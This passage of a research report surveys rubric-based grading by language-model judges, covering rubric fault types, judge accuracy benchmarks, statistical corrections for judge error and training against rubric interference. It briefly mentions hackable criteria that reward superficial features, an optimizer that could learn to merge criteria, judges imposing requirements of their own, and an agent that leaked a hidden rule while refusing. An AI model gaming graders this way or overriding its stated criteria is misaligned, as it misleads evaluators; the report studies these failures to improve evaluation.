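| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered repeatedly | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| The same, with weights corrected for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

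Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. The Meta researchers blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge.

Ties may be part of the explanation. In this experiment, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the response with the higher total wins. Two responses that both meet a few broad criteria get the same total. If ties count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50% even when the wrong response never scores higher. In RubricBench, the judge goes through the checklist and then has to choose one response, which could explain why similar rubrics did less harm there.

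Adding sample responses produced a large gain only for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. In the other three columns, it brought accuracy back to slightly below the level without a rubric.

The full repair has several steps:

1. A model sees the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes about seven criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
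3. The method removes any criterion that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. It also removes criteria that largely repeat others.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the method has rejected 15 proposals. This usually leaves about 20 criteria.
5. The overlap correction described earlier then adjusts the weights.

A formula shows why overlap matters. Suppose a rubric has $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each leans towards the better response by an amount $\mu$, has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of the others. The researchers' upper limit on the probability of choosing the wrong response then becomes

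$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the number of independent criteria the rubric is equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and twenty to only 3.0. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty are equivalent to 6.9. Adding criteria therefore helps much more if they test something the existing ones don't.

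Some of the improvement on JudgeBench probably comes from the samples rather than from better criteria. GPT-4o scored 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini, but 62.3% when they came from GPT-4o itself. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so samples from a stronger model may reveal it. Even so, 62.3% is higher than the 55.6% without a rubric.

### The RIFT fault types, with corrections

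*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric faults based on criticisms of real rubrics. For the first version, three experts reviewed 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and some by models. GPT-5.2 grouped the experts' initial criticisms into draft types. The experts then revised these over four rounds, until they found nothing new, and ended with eight types.

The later version has nine. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", which used to be one type, adds faulty weights, and drops "low signal".

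The examples below are invented. The task is to tell tenants, in at most 100 words, that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12, and that they should call the caretaker on 555 0142 if it isn't back by 1.

| Fault | What is wrong | Faulty criterion | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The grader has to rely on taste | "The notice is clear" | "Says that the water will be off on Tuesday" |
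| Ungrounded verification | The grader has nothing to check the fact against | "The phone number is correct" | "The phone number is 555 0142" |
| Non-atomic | One verdict covers several requirements | "Gives the day, the hours and the phone number" | Write one criterion for each |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | Nothing about length | Add "Has at most 100 words" |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "Writes the hours as 09:00–12:00" | "Gives the hours as 9 to 12, in any format" |
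| Redundant | The same thing counts twice | "Names Tuesday" and "Says which day is affected" | Keep one |
| Hackable | A superficial feature earns the points | "Contains the word 'caretaker'" | "Says to call the caretaker if the water isn't back by 1" |
| Misaligned | The criterion tests something else | "Suggests ways to save water" | Delete it |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main task | 5 points for the word limit, 1 for the right day | 1 point for the word limit, 5 for the right day |

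A low-signal rubric gives nearly the same score to good and bad responses. A criterion such as "The notice is in English" does little to separate them, because almost every response passes.

Fixing one fault can cause another. Replacing "clear" with something more exact may make the criterion too rigid, and splitting a bundled criterion can leave two parts that overlap. Related criteria aren't necessarily redundant, though. A response can be valid JSON (a standard data format) and still lack a required field, so validity and the presence of required fields are separate checks.

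### How well software detects the faults

In the first version of RIFT, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 its fault definitions and asked it to find faults in 50 expert-labelled rubrics. The table shows how common each fault was and the model's F1 score. The last column, calculated for this report, is a rough baseline. It shows the F1 score of a program that flags every rubric, assuming the test rubrics had faults at the same rates.

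| Fault (first version) | In experts' rubrics | In generated rubrics | F1, GPT-5.2 | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 53% | 87% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 26% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 42% | 47% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Redundant | 26% | 23% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Low signal | 21% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
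| Hackable | 0% | 13% | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The best score, 0.86 for subjective language, is therefore less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.2 was much more useful for finding redundant, misaligned and low-signal rubrics. It missed every hackable rubric, though there seem to have been only about four.

The human labels are also imperfect. The three experts agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64, and they agreed least on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid.

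The later version of RIFT avoids uncertain labels by adding the faults deliberately. Qi and colleagues made 720 faulty versions of 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks. Each faulty rubric has one type of fault, usually in about half of its criteria.

They then calculated 17 signals for each rubric, many of them borrowed from educational and psychological testing. The most informative was the content validity ratio. GPT-5.5 plays five experts suited to the task, such as a medical director and a documentation auditor, and each says whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of $N$ experts say yes, the ratio is

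$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, four votes give a score of 0.6 and no votes give −1. The average score fell sharply when the researchers made criteria hackable, rigid or misaligned. The drops were similar with a panel of three other models, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5.

Other signals detect other faults. For example, a measure of redundancy rose only when the researchers added duplicates. A simple classifier using all 17 signals identified the right fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a strong language model asked directly and 12.5% for random guessing among the eight types the classifier covered.

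Real faults are probably harder to identify, because a rubric can have several at once and they may affect only one or two criteria. The classifier also only had to name a fault in a rubric known to have one, which is easier than deciding whether a rubric is sound.

The average relevance of a rubric's criteria can be a misleading signal of its quality. When the researchers merged criteria, which makes a rubric worse, average relevance went up because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A system optimized for average relevance could therefore learn to merge criteria.

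The ninth fault, bad weighting, needs separate measures. Moving points from essential to minor criteria left 16 of the 17 signals unchanged, because the wording stayed the same.

### Faults in rubrics written by people

Experts make many of the same mistakes as models. In the first version of RIFT, about half of the expert-written rubrics used vague terms or left out a requirement, and 63% were misaligned or too rigid, three times the share for generated rubrics. These percentages are rough, as they are consistent with samples of only 19 expert and 30 generated rubrics. But the difference makes sense, because an expert who has a particular good answer in mind may turn its details into requirements. Some of PaperBench's leaf criteria may have this fault, since its rubrics require some things that the papers being replicated don't specify.

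Experts also get weights wrong. In the later version of RIFT, Qi and colleagues compared the weights in expert rubrics with the simulated panel's judgments of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, criteria that the panel considered more essential tended to have lower weights. The panel consists of models, so some of these cases may be the panel's mistakes.

Expert authorship is therefore probably not the only reason the RubricBench criteria worked so well. Two people drafted each rubric, a third merged the drafts, and the team checked for overlaps and contradictions. The generated rubrics had no such review, so part of the 26-point gap may come from the editing. Giving model-written drafts the same review would show how much. Qi and colleagues similarly recommend using models for broad coverage and experts to correct the details.

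It's less clear whether people should look at responses before writing criteria. The RubricBench experts weren't allowed to, so that they wouldn't tailor their criteria to a particular response. But Siro and colleagues cite a study in which people often formed their criteria only as they read a model's outputs.

A reasonable compromise is to write the rubric from the task and then test it on responses. The writer can try to produce a bad response that gets full marks, which would reveal hackable or missing criteria. They can also try to produce a good response that loses points, which would reveal rigid or misaligned criteria. To check the weights, they can calculate the score of a response that fails the main task but does everything else. With the faulty weights in the tenants' notice example, a message that kept to 100 words but gave the wrong day would still get 5 of the 6 points.

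## RuVerBench: how accurately language models check a single criterion

Even a faultless rubric gives wrong scores if the judge misapplies it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one piece of work with one criterion. The judge must decide whether the work meets the criterion, and its answer is compared with a verdict decided by people.

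### Where the criteria and labels come from

Of these cases, 1,615 are about research reports by AI agents, with criteria from the benchmarks ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II. The other 843 are about coding agents, with criteria from OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow the instructions of users and software projects. The reports average about 7,100 tokens. In the coding cases, the judge reads a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did, which averages 49,400 tokens.

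Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depend on taste or missing information, combine several independent conditions, or duplicate others. For example, nobody can check whether a report uses "the most up-to-date information" unless the task fixes a date. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable. Removing them makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than ordinary grading, because many real rubrics contain vague criteria, as the RIFT experts found.

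Two groups then labelled every case independently, one made up of hired annotators chosen after a trial and the other internal. The groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

The coding agents met 83% of their criteria, so Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives no advantage to a judge that passes everything. They calculate it for each of four types of criterion and average the four scores.

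### Accuracy by type of criterion

The table shows five of the 18 judges, first on research reports and then on coding transcripts.

| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: average | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| Reports: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| Reports: numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
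| Reports: logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| Reports: facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| Coding: average | 86.5 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 71.6 |
| Coding: task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| Coding: planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Coding: tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding: rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 66.8 |

The best model judges scored close to the averages of the two human groups, which were 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding. The coding average combines 94.8 for the hired annotators with 86.2 for the internal group. GPT-5.4 scored higher on coding than the internal group but more than five points lower than the hired annotators.

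The comparison also favours the people, because any verdict the two groups agreed on counted as correct. A group could therefore lose points only on the 10% of cases where they disagreed, while a model could lose points on any case, including those where both groups made the same mistake.

In reports, criteria about format and numbers are easier to check than criteria about logic and facts. In coding, criteria about tools and rules tend to be the hardest, because the judge may have to find every relevant action in a long transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 86.0 on task criteria but 72.1 on tool criteria.

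The scores for individual types of coding criterion are rough. For example, there are only about 92 tool criteria, and about 16 of them would be unmet if the usual share are. One wrong verdict on those 16 would lower the tool score by three points.

### Giving too much credit or asking for too much

Peng and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts and found two common patterns. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it were complete. For example, one criterion required an agent not to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the agent because it had refused.

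In other cases, the judge adds a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a failing grade to a report that described GitHub's filters for copied code, because the report didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced a requirement with one of its own. The criterion said the agent must write in Chinese, but the judge passed an agent that wrote in English because the user had written in English.

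A judge's strictness depends on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding but strict on the facts and format of reports.

### Prompt wording, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested three common ways of running a judge on a fixed fifth of the cases, using six models.

RuVerBench first tested two versions of the prompt, a strict one that required explicit and complete evidence and a flexible one that allowed equivalent wording. No single wording suited every model. On reports, neither version changed any model's score by more than four points, but on coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

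Second, RuVerBench tested grading several criteria in one call. On reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, and most lost about 20 to 35 points with five. Joint grading saves a lot of money on long transcripts because the judge reads each one only once, but here it made many verdicts unreliable.

The size of these changes is uncertain. The coding sample has about 169 cases. Perhaps 29 of them are unmet, and only about three of those would concern planning. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by four points.

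Third, they asked the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. On coding, five votes added up to 4.3 points, and on reports about one point at most. If a judge is right about a given criterion with probability $p$ on each try, the majority of $k$ votes (an odd number) is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.7$, taking the majority of three raises the chance of a correct verdict to 78%, but if $p = 0.3$, it lowers the chance to 22%. Voting therefore reduces occasional mistakes but makes systematic ones more likely. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and adding votes made those errors more consistent.

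### What judge error does to scores

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of met criteria and 85% of unmet ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, close to that of the best coding judge. If a model meets 40% of its criteria, the judge passes 95% of those and wrongly passes 15% of the other 60%, so the model appears to meet 0.95 × 40% + 0.15 × 60% = 47% of its criteria.

In general, if $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the share of met criteria judged correctly and $q_0$ the share of unmet ones judged correctly, the apparent pass rate is

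$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

| True pass rate | Apparent pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 91% |

This judge overstates the scores of weak models and understates those of strong ones, so the ten-point gap between models at 40% and 50% shrinks to eight. The apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's $J$, which is $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.8. $J$ also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy of 71.6% on coding would shrink a ten-point gap to about four points.

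If a response must meet ten criteria to pass and errors are independent across criteria, this judge would pass only 60% of responses that meet all ten and 9% of those that miss one.

### When the error can be corrected

If the two rates are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true pass rate, a method that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

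An apparent 47% becomes (0.47 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.8 = 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges. It estimates the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of cases that people label and the judge also grades.

The calibration set is itself a sample, so the correction adds uncertainty. With $n$ ordinary verdicts, $m_1$ labelled met cases and $m_0$ labelled unmet ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

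$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled cases of each kind, the corrected estimate in the example is 40%, with a margin of about seven points. The uncorrected 47% has a margin of only three points, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Uncertainty about unmet cases contributes six times as much here as uncertainty about met ones, so any extra labels would be best used on unmet cases. Lee and colleagues describe a procedure for allocating labels this way.

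The same correction works for comparing two models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. In the next example, the judge marks model B's failures as passes more often than model A's, perhaps because B writes more convincing partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 45% |
| Met criteria judged correctly | 95% | 95% |
| Unmet criteria judged correctly | 85% | 75% |
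| Apparent pass rate | 55% | 56.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 51.9% |

B falsely appears to be ahead, and the shared correction slightly widens its lead. More verdicts from the same judge won't help, since they contain the same error. The evaluator needs separate human labels for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Using one set of error rates for both models put the weaker one clearly ahead. In mathematics, the judges' error rates were more similar across the two models, and the corrections worked better.

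Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model before sharing a correction. Each model then needs its own labels, which reduces the savings. In simulations, it was more reliable to start from human labels on each model's own responses and use the judge's verdicts only to reduce random error.

Correcting the total also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In Zhu's experiment on short science answers, five of 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rewriting those five items might help more than any adjustment to the total.

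### Small judges with an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) later reported much more favourable results for cheap judges. The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

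Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Luna's answers scored up to 14 percentage points higher when it used more reasoning effort, but more effort in judging changed any judge's scores by less than one point. More expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores.

Lin then removed parts of the marking guidance for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders.

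| Guidance for the judge | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answer mattered much more than the criteria, despite the paper's title. Without the official answer, scores rose by 7 percentage points, and reasoning effort began to matter. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between answers shrank to about a third of their previous size.

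The main weakness is that no human marked the answers. Lin checked the ends of the scale, where blank answers always got zero and official answers averaged 99%. But this doesn't show that the judges were right about partly correct answers, which are the hardest to mark. Only five of the 12 questions separated the answers well enough to measure a change in spread. The essays got nearly the same mark under every kind of guidance, so we can't tell from this study whether the judges recognise good prose.

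SWE Atlas provides similar evidence, comparing three judge models with people on 200 verdicts about coding work. Kappa was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, and macro-F1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. On a sample this small, the difference in kappa between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is only about four verdicts.

The SWE Atlas criteria are unusually clear after the expert audit described earlier. Many also state the answer, such as a specific fact that the response must report. The judge's task is also easier because it grades a finished answer or code change rather than a long transcript.

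### Disputed criteria and legal answers

Judges look much worse in *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), mainly because of how it chose its cases. *RubricEval* started with 20,685 criteria for whether a response follows its instructions. Four models graded each response's whole checklist, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the disputed criteria one at a time. If all four now agreed, the case went into the Easy set. If not, two stronger models reviewed their arguments, and the case went into the Hard set if both reached the same verdict. This left 2,034 Easy and 1,452 Hard cases.

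GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on Easy cases and 56.0% on Hard ones. On the Hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 84.8%. But o3 had an advantage because it was one of the two models that set the Hard labels. When people checked 160 cases from both sets, they agreed with only 85% of the labels. If the people were right, a perfect judge would score only about 85%, so the best results may be close to the highest possible score.

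Pan and colleagues also found that grading criteria one at a time was more accurate than grading the whole checklist. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% one at a time and 70.4% on whole checklists. This comparison is biased because the benchmark contains only criteria that caused disagreement when models graded whole checklists. In a fairer test, three judges graded one model's responses to CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. The scores they gave were closer together with separate criteria and reasoning (62% to 74%) than with whole checklists and no reasoning (55% to 80%).

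German legal exams are also difficult to grade, but because people disagree about what a good answer is worth. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade case solutions on ten dimensions, with an expert's solution as a reference. Three reviewers also graded 45 of the solutions without knowing who or what had written them.

The judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. On a 100-point scale, the judge was typically about 11 points away from the reviewers' average. The three reviewers also differed among themselves, with their highest and lowest grades 24 points apart on average. Overall, the judge was neither stricter nor more lenient than the reviewers.

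Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer by comparing how closely each matched the other reviewers' grades. They gave the judge a small allowance because it is cheaper. The judge passed against three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, with or without AI help.

On solutions written entirely by models, it passed against none, and the correlation with human grades fell to 0.64. A benchmark mostly uses its judge on model-written answers, so a test on human answers could overstate the judge's accuracy. But there were only 15 model-written solutions, and Nagl and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish the result firmly.

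### Different judges, similar mistakes

A second judge of a different kind might catch an unreliable judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human labels. A decision model assigns a probability to each permitted answer without writing any text.

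The decision models were often about as accurate as the other judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but they made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with rating scales and found that the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

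Combining judges therefore helped little. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the cut-off for uncertainty was chosen in hindsight. Taking the middle verdict of several judges never gave a statistically significant gain.

Some of these shared errors may come from the labels or the wording of the criteria. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The human raters also sometimes had instructions that the judges never saw. Judges that haven't been told about a convention may all make the same natural guess.

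Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on RuVerBench. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. That is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges shared divided by all the errors either made, about 28% of one judge's errors on reports were also made by the other. If the judges erred independently, the figure would be about 7%, the typical error rate.

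The two results are therefore compatible. Judges share more errors than chance would produce, especially confident errors, but on clear criteria usually only one judge makes a given error. So a panel of different models might help more than it did for Rao and Callison-Burch. Peng and colleagues didn't test one, since their votes all came from the same model.

### Why the accuracy figures differ

Much of the difference in measured accuracy between studies comes from how clear the correct verdict is. RuVerBench and SWE Atlas removed ambiguous criteria, RubricEval kept only disputed ones, and legal graders disagree with one another even when they use the same reference solution. The labels limit measured accuracy however good the judge is. On HealthBench's broad consensus criteria, the five judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched physicians' verdicts 70% to 80% of the time, about as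 often as physicians agree with one another.

Length seems to explain much of the disagreement about small judges. Lin's answers averaged roughly 230 to 540 characters, while RuVerBench's coding transcripts run to tens of thousands of words. The small Qwen3.5-9B was less than 7 points behind the best judge on reports but almost 18 behind on transcripts. Length may not be the only cause, because the transcripts are also judged on different kinds of criteria, and Peng and colleagues didn't test shortened versions. PaperBench's judge also did worst on code, even though software had already narrowed its input to the relevant files.

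An official answer helps most when the judge couldn't have worked it out and there is little room for other good answers. The judge then only has to compare the response with the official answer, which a small model can do. In law, a sound solution may use different reasoning from the official answer, so the judge still has to decide whether the difference matters. An official answer also doesn't show where in a 50,000-token transcript an agent broke a rule. None of these studies tested whether a cheap model could grade such a transcript well if software first picked out the relevant passages.

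## The rubric interference experiments: verdicts that depend on what else is graded

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, examines how a judge's verdict on one criterion changes when it grades other criteria at the same time. Joint grading takes less compute than grading each criterion in isolation, but on RuVerBench it made verdicts on coding transcripts much less accurate.

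The researchers start from a condition that an ideal judge would meet. Let $M(c,R)[r]$ be the verdict that judge $M$ gives on criterion $r$ when it grades conversation $c$ with the list $R$. For any two lists $R$ and $R'$ that both contain $r$, the verdict should be the same:

$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

The verdict on a criterion should depend only on that criterion and the conversation, including the response. The researchers call any departure from this "rubric interference".

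### Four changes to the list

Each of their four tests changes the list and leaves the response alone.

| Test | Change to the list | Verdicts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | From one criterion to the full list | Isolated and joint |
| Subsetting | From a small set to a larger one that contains it | Those on the shared criteria |
| Reordering | Same criteria, different order | Before and after |
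| Noise | Criteria from unrelated conversations added | Before and after |

They tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3, along with Llama-3.1-8B, on HealthBench, FLASK and ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with graded criteria. No list had more than ten criteria. The table shows results for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. "Full match" is the share of responses for which every verdict stayed the same.

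| Test | HealthBench, criteria that agree | HealthBench, full match | ResearchQA, criteria that agree | ResearchQA, full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Reordering | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Noise | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

The first two figures for expansion are compatible because a full match requires every verdict on the list to stay the same. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all of them will do so in 38% of lists with eight criteria (0.887⁸ ≈ 0.38) and 30% of lists with ten. The researchers also drew random subsets of fixed sizes from the HealthBench lists, which allows a more exact check.

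| Criteria in the list | Criteria that agree | Full match expected by multiplication | Full match observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37.3% | 35.0% |

The close fit suggests that the changed verdicts are spread across many responses. If they were concentrated in a few difficult ones, more responses would match fully.

Agreement on HealthBench is barely lower with eight criteria than with two, so most of the drop seems to come from adding a second criterion. Splitting a long list into pairs wouldn't help much there. On ResearchQA, longer lists widen the average gap between isolated and joint scores, from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

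The HealthBench test set had only 50 conversations, so 36% means 18 of them, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way.

Random variation can't explain most of the 11.3% disagreement between isolated and joint verdicts. When the researchers repeated an evaluation with a different random seed, each judge changed its verdict at most 2% of the time.

Some verdicts may also be so close that any change to the prompt, even an extra blank line, would flip them. Repeated runs cannot rule this out, and the study includes no neutral change for comparison.

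In one FLASK example, a response fills in a missing term with "business ethics management" and cites no source. Qwen3-14B gave it 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it graded each skill separately. When it graded the skills together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The total is 10 both times, so it doesn't show the change, and a developer who relied on the subscores might try to fix the wrong problem.

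### SARA: training a judge towards its isolated judgments

The researchers' remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the judge's own isolated grading as the training target, so it needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge grades a full list, writing a short explanation and a verdict for each criterion.
2. Software splits this text into one piece per criterion.
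3. A second, slowly updated copy of the judge reads each explanation with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It calculates how likely each next token would be.
4. Training moves the first judge's probabilities towards those of the copy.

The full training objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term measures the gap in step 4 and covers only the explanations. The second keeps the format and verdicts close to what the copy would write if it saw the full list. SARA therefore changes the explanation, and the verdict tends to change with it, but the judge is never trained directly to repeat an isolated verdict. During training, the researchers also shuffle the lists and sometimes add irrelevant criteria.

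The next table shows the share of responses with a full match between isolated and joint verdicts, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

SARA didn't help Qwen3-32B on full HealthBench lists, where agreement on single criteria fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that yes/no verdicts give a weaker training signal than graded ones. But Qwen3-14B rose from 87.4% to 90.3% on the same yes/no criteria, so neither reason seems sufficient. With 50 conversations, chance may explain part of the result.

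The training partly carries over to other tasks. Qwen3-14B trained only on ResearchQA matched its isolated verdicts on 82.0% of FLASK scores, up from 72.2% without training. The training works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning mixes several criteria and is hard to split. In reasoning mode, full matches on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%. The trained judges also write longer explanations (762 tokens instead of 466 for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench), which offsets some of the savings from joint grading.

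### Whether isolated verdicts are better

SARA assumes that isolated verdicts are the right ones to copy. To check this assumption, the researchers compared HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge.

| Judge | Isolated, before → after | Joint, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% → 70.6% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% → 80.6% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
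| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% → 82.3% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% → 70.0% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

The researchers write that training preserved or improved agreement with GPT-4.1, but for Qwen3-8B agreement fell in both modes. Before training, the two smallest judges agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they graded criteria jointly, so isolated verdicts look like a questionable target for them. The researchers acknowledge that isolated verdicts can be wrong and that a related criterion may supply useful context. GPT-4.1 isn't a fully reliable reference either, especially where physicians disagree.

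Other evidence favours isolated grading more clearly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that joint grading matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than isolated grading did in seven of eight settings. Under joint grading, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, particularly on criteria in the first part and the middle of the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The reference verdicts came from models here too, so the result may partly reflect tendencies the models share.

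Rao and Callison-Burch compared decision models with language-model judges, and mainly had the language models grade one criterion at a time. Earlier work recommends this to avoid halo effects, in which a grader's general impression influences the marks for individual qualities. Psychologists described this effect in human raters as early as 1920. Ten separate calls needn't cost ten times as much as one, because Autorubric reuses the stored part of the prompt that the calls share.

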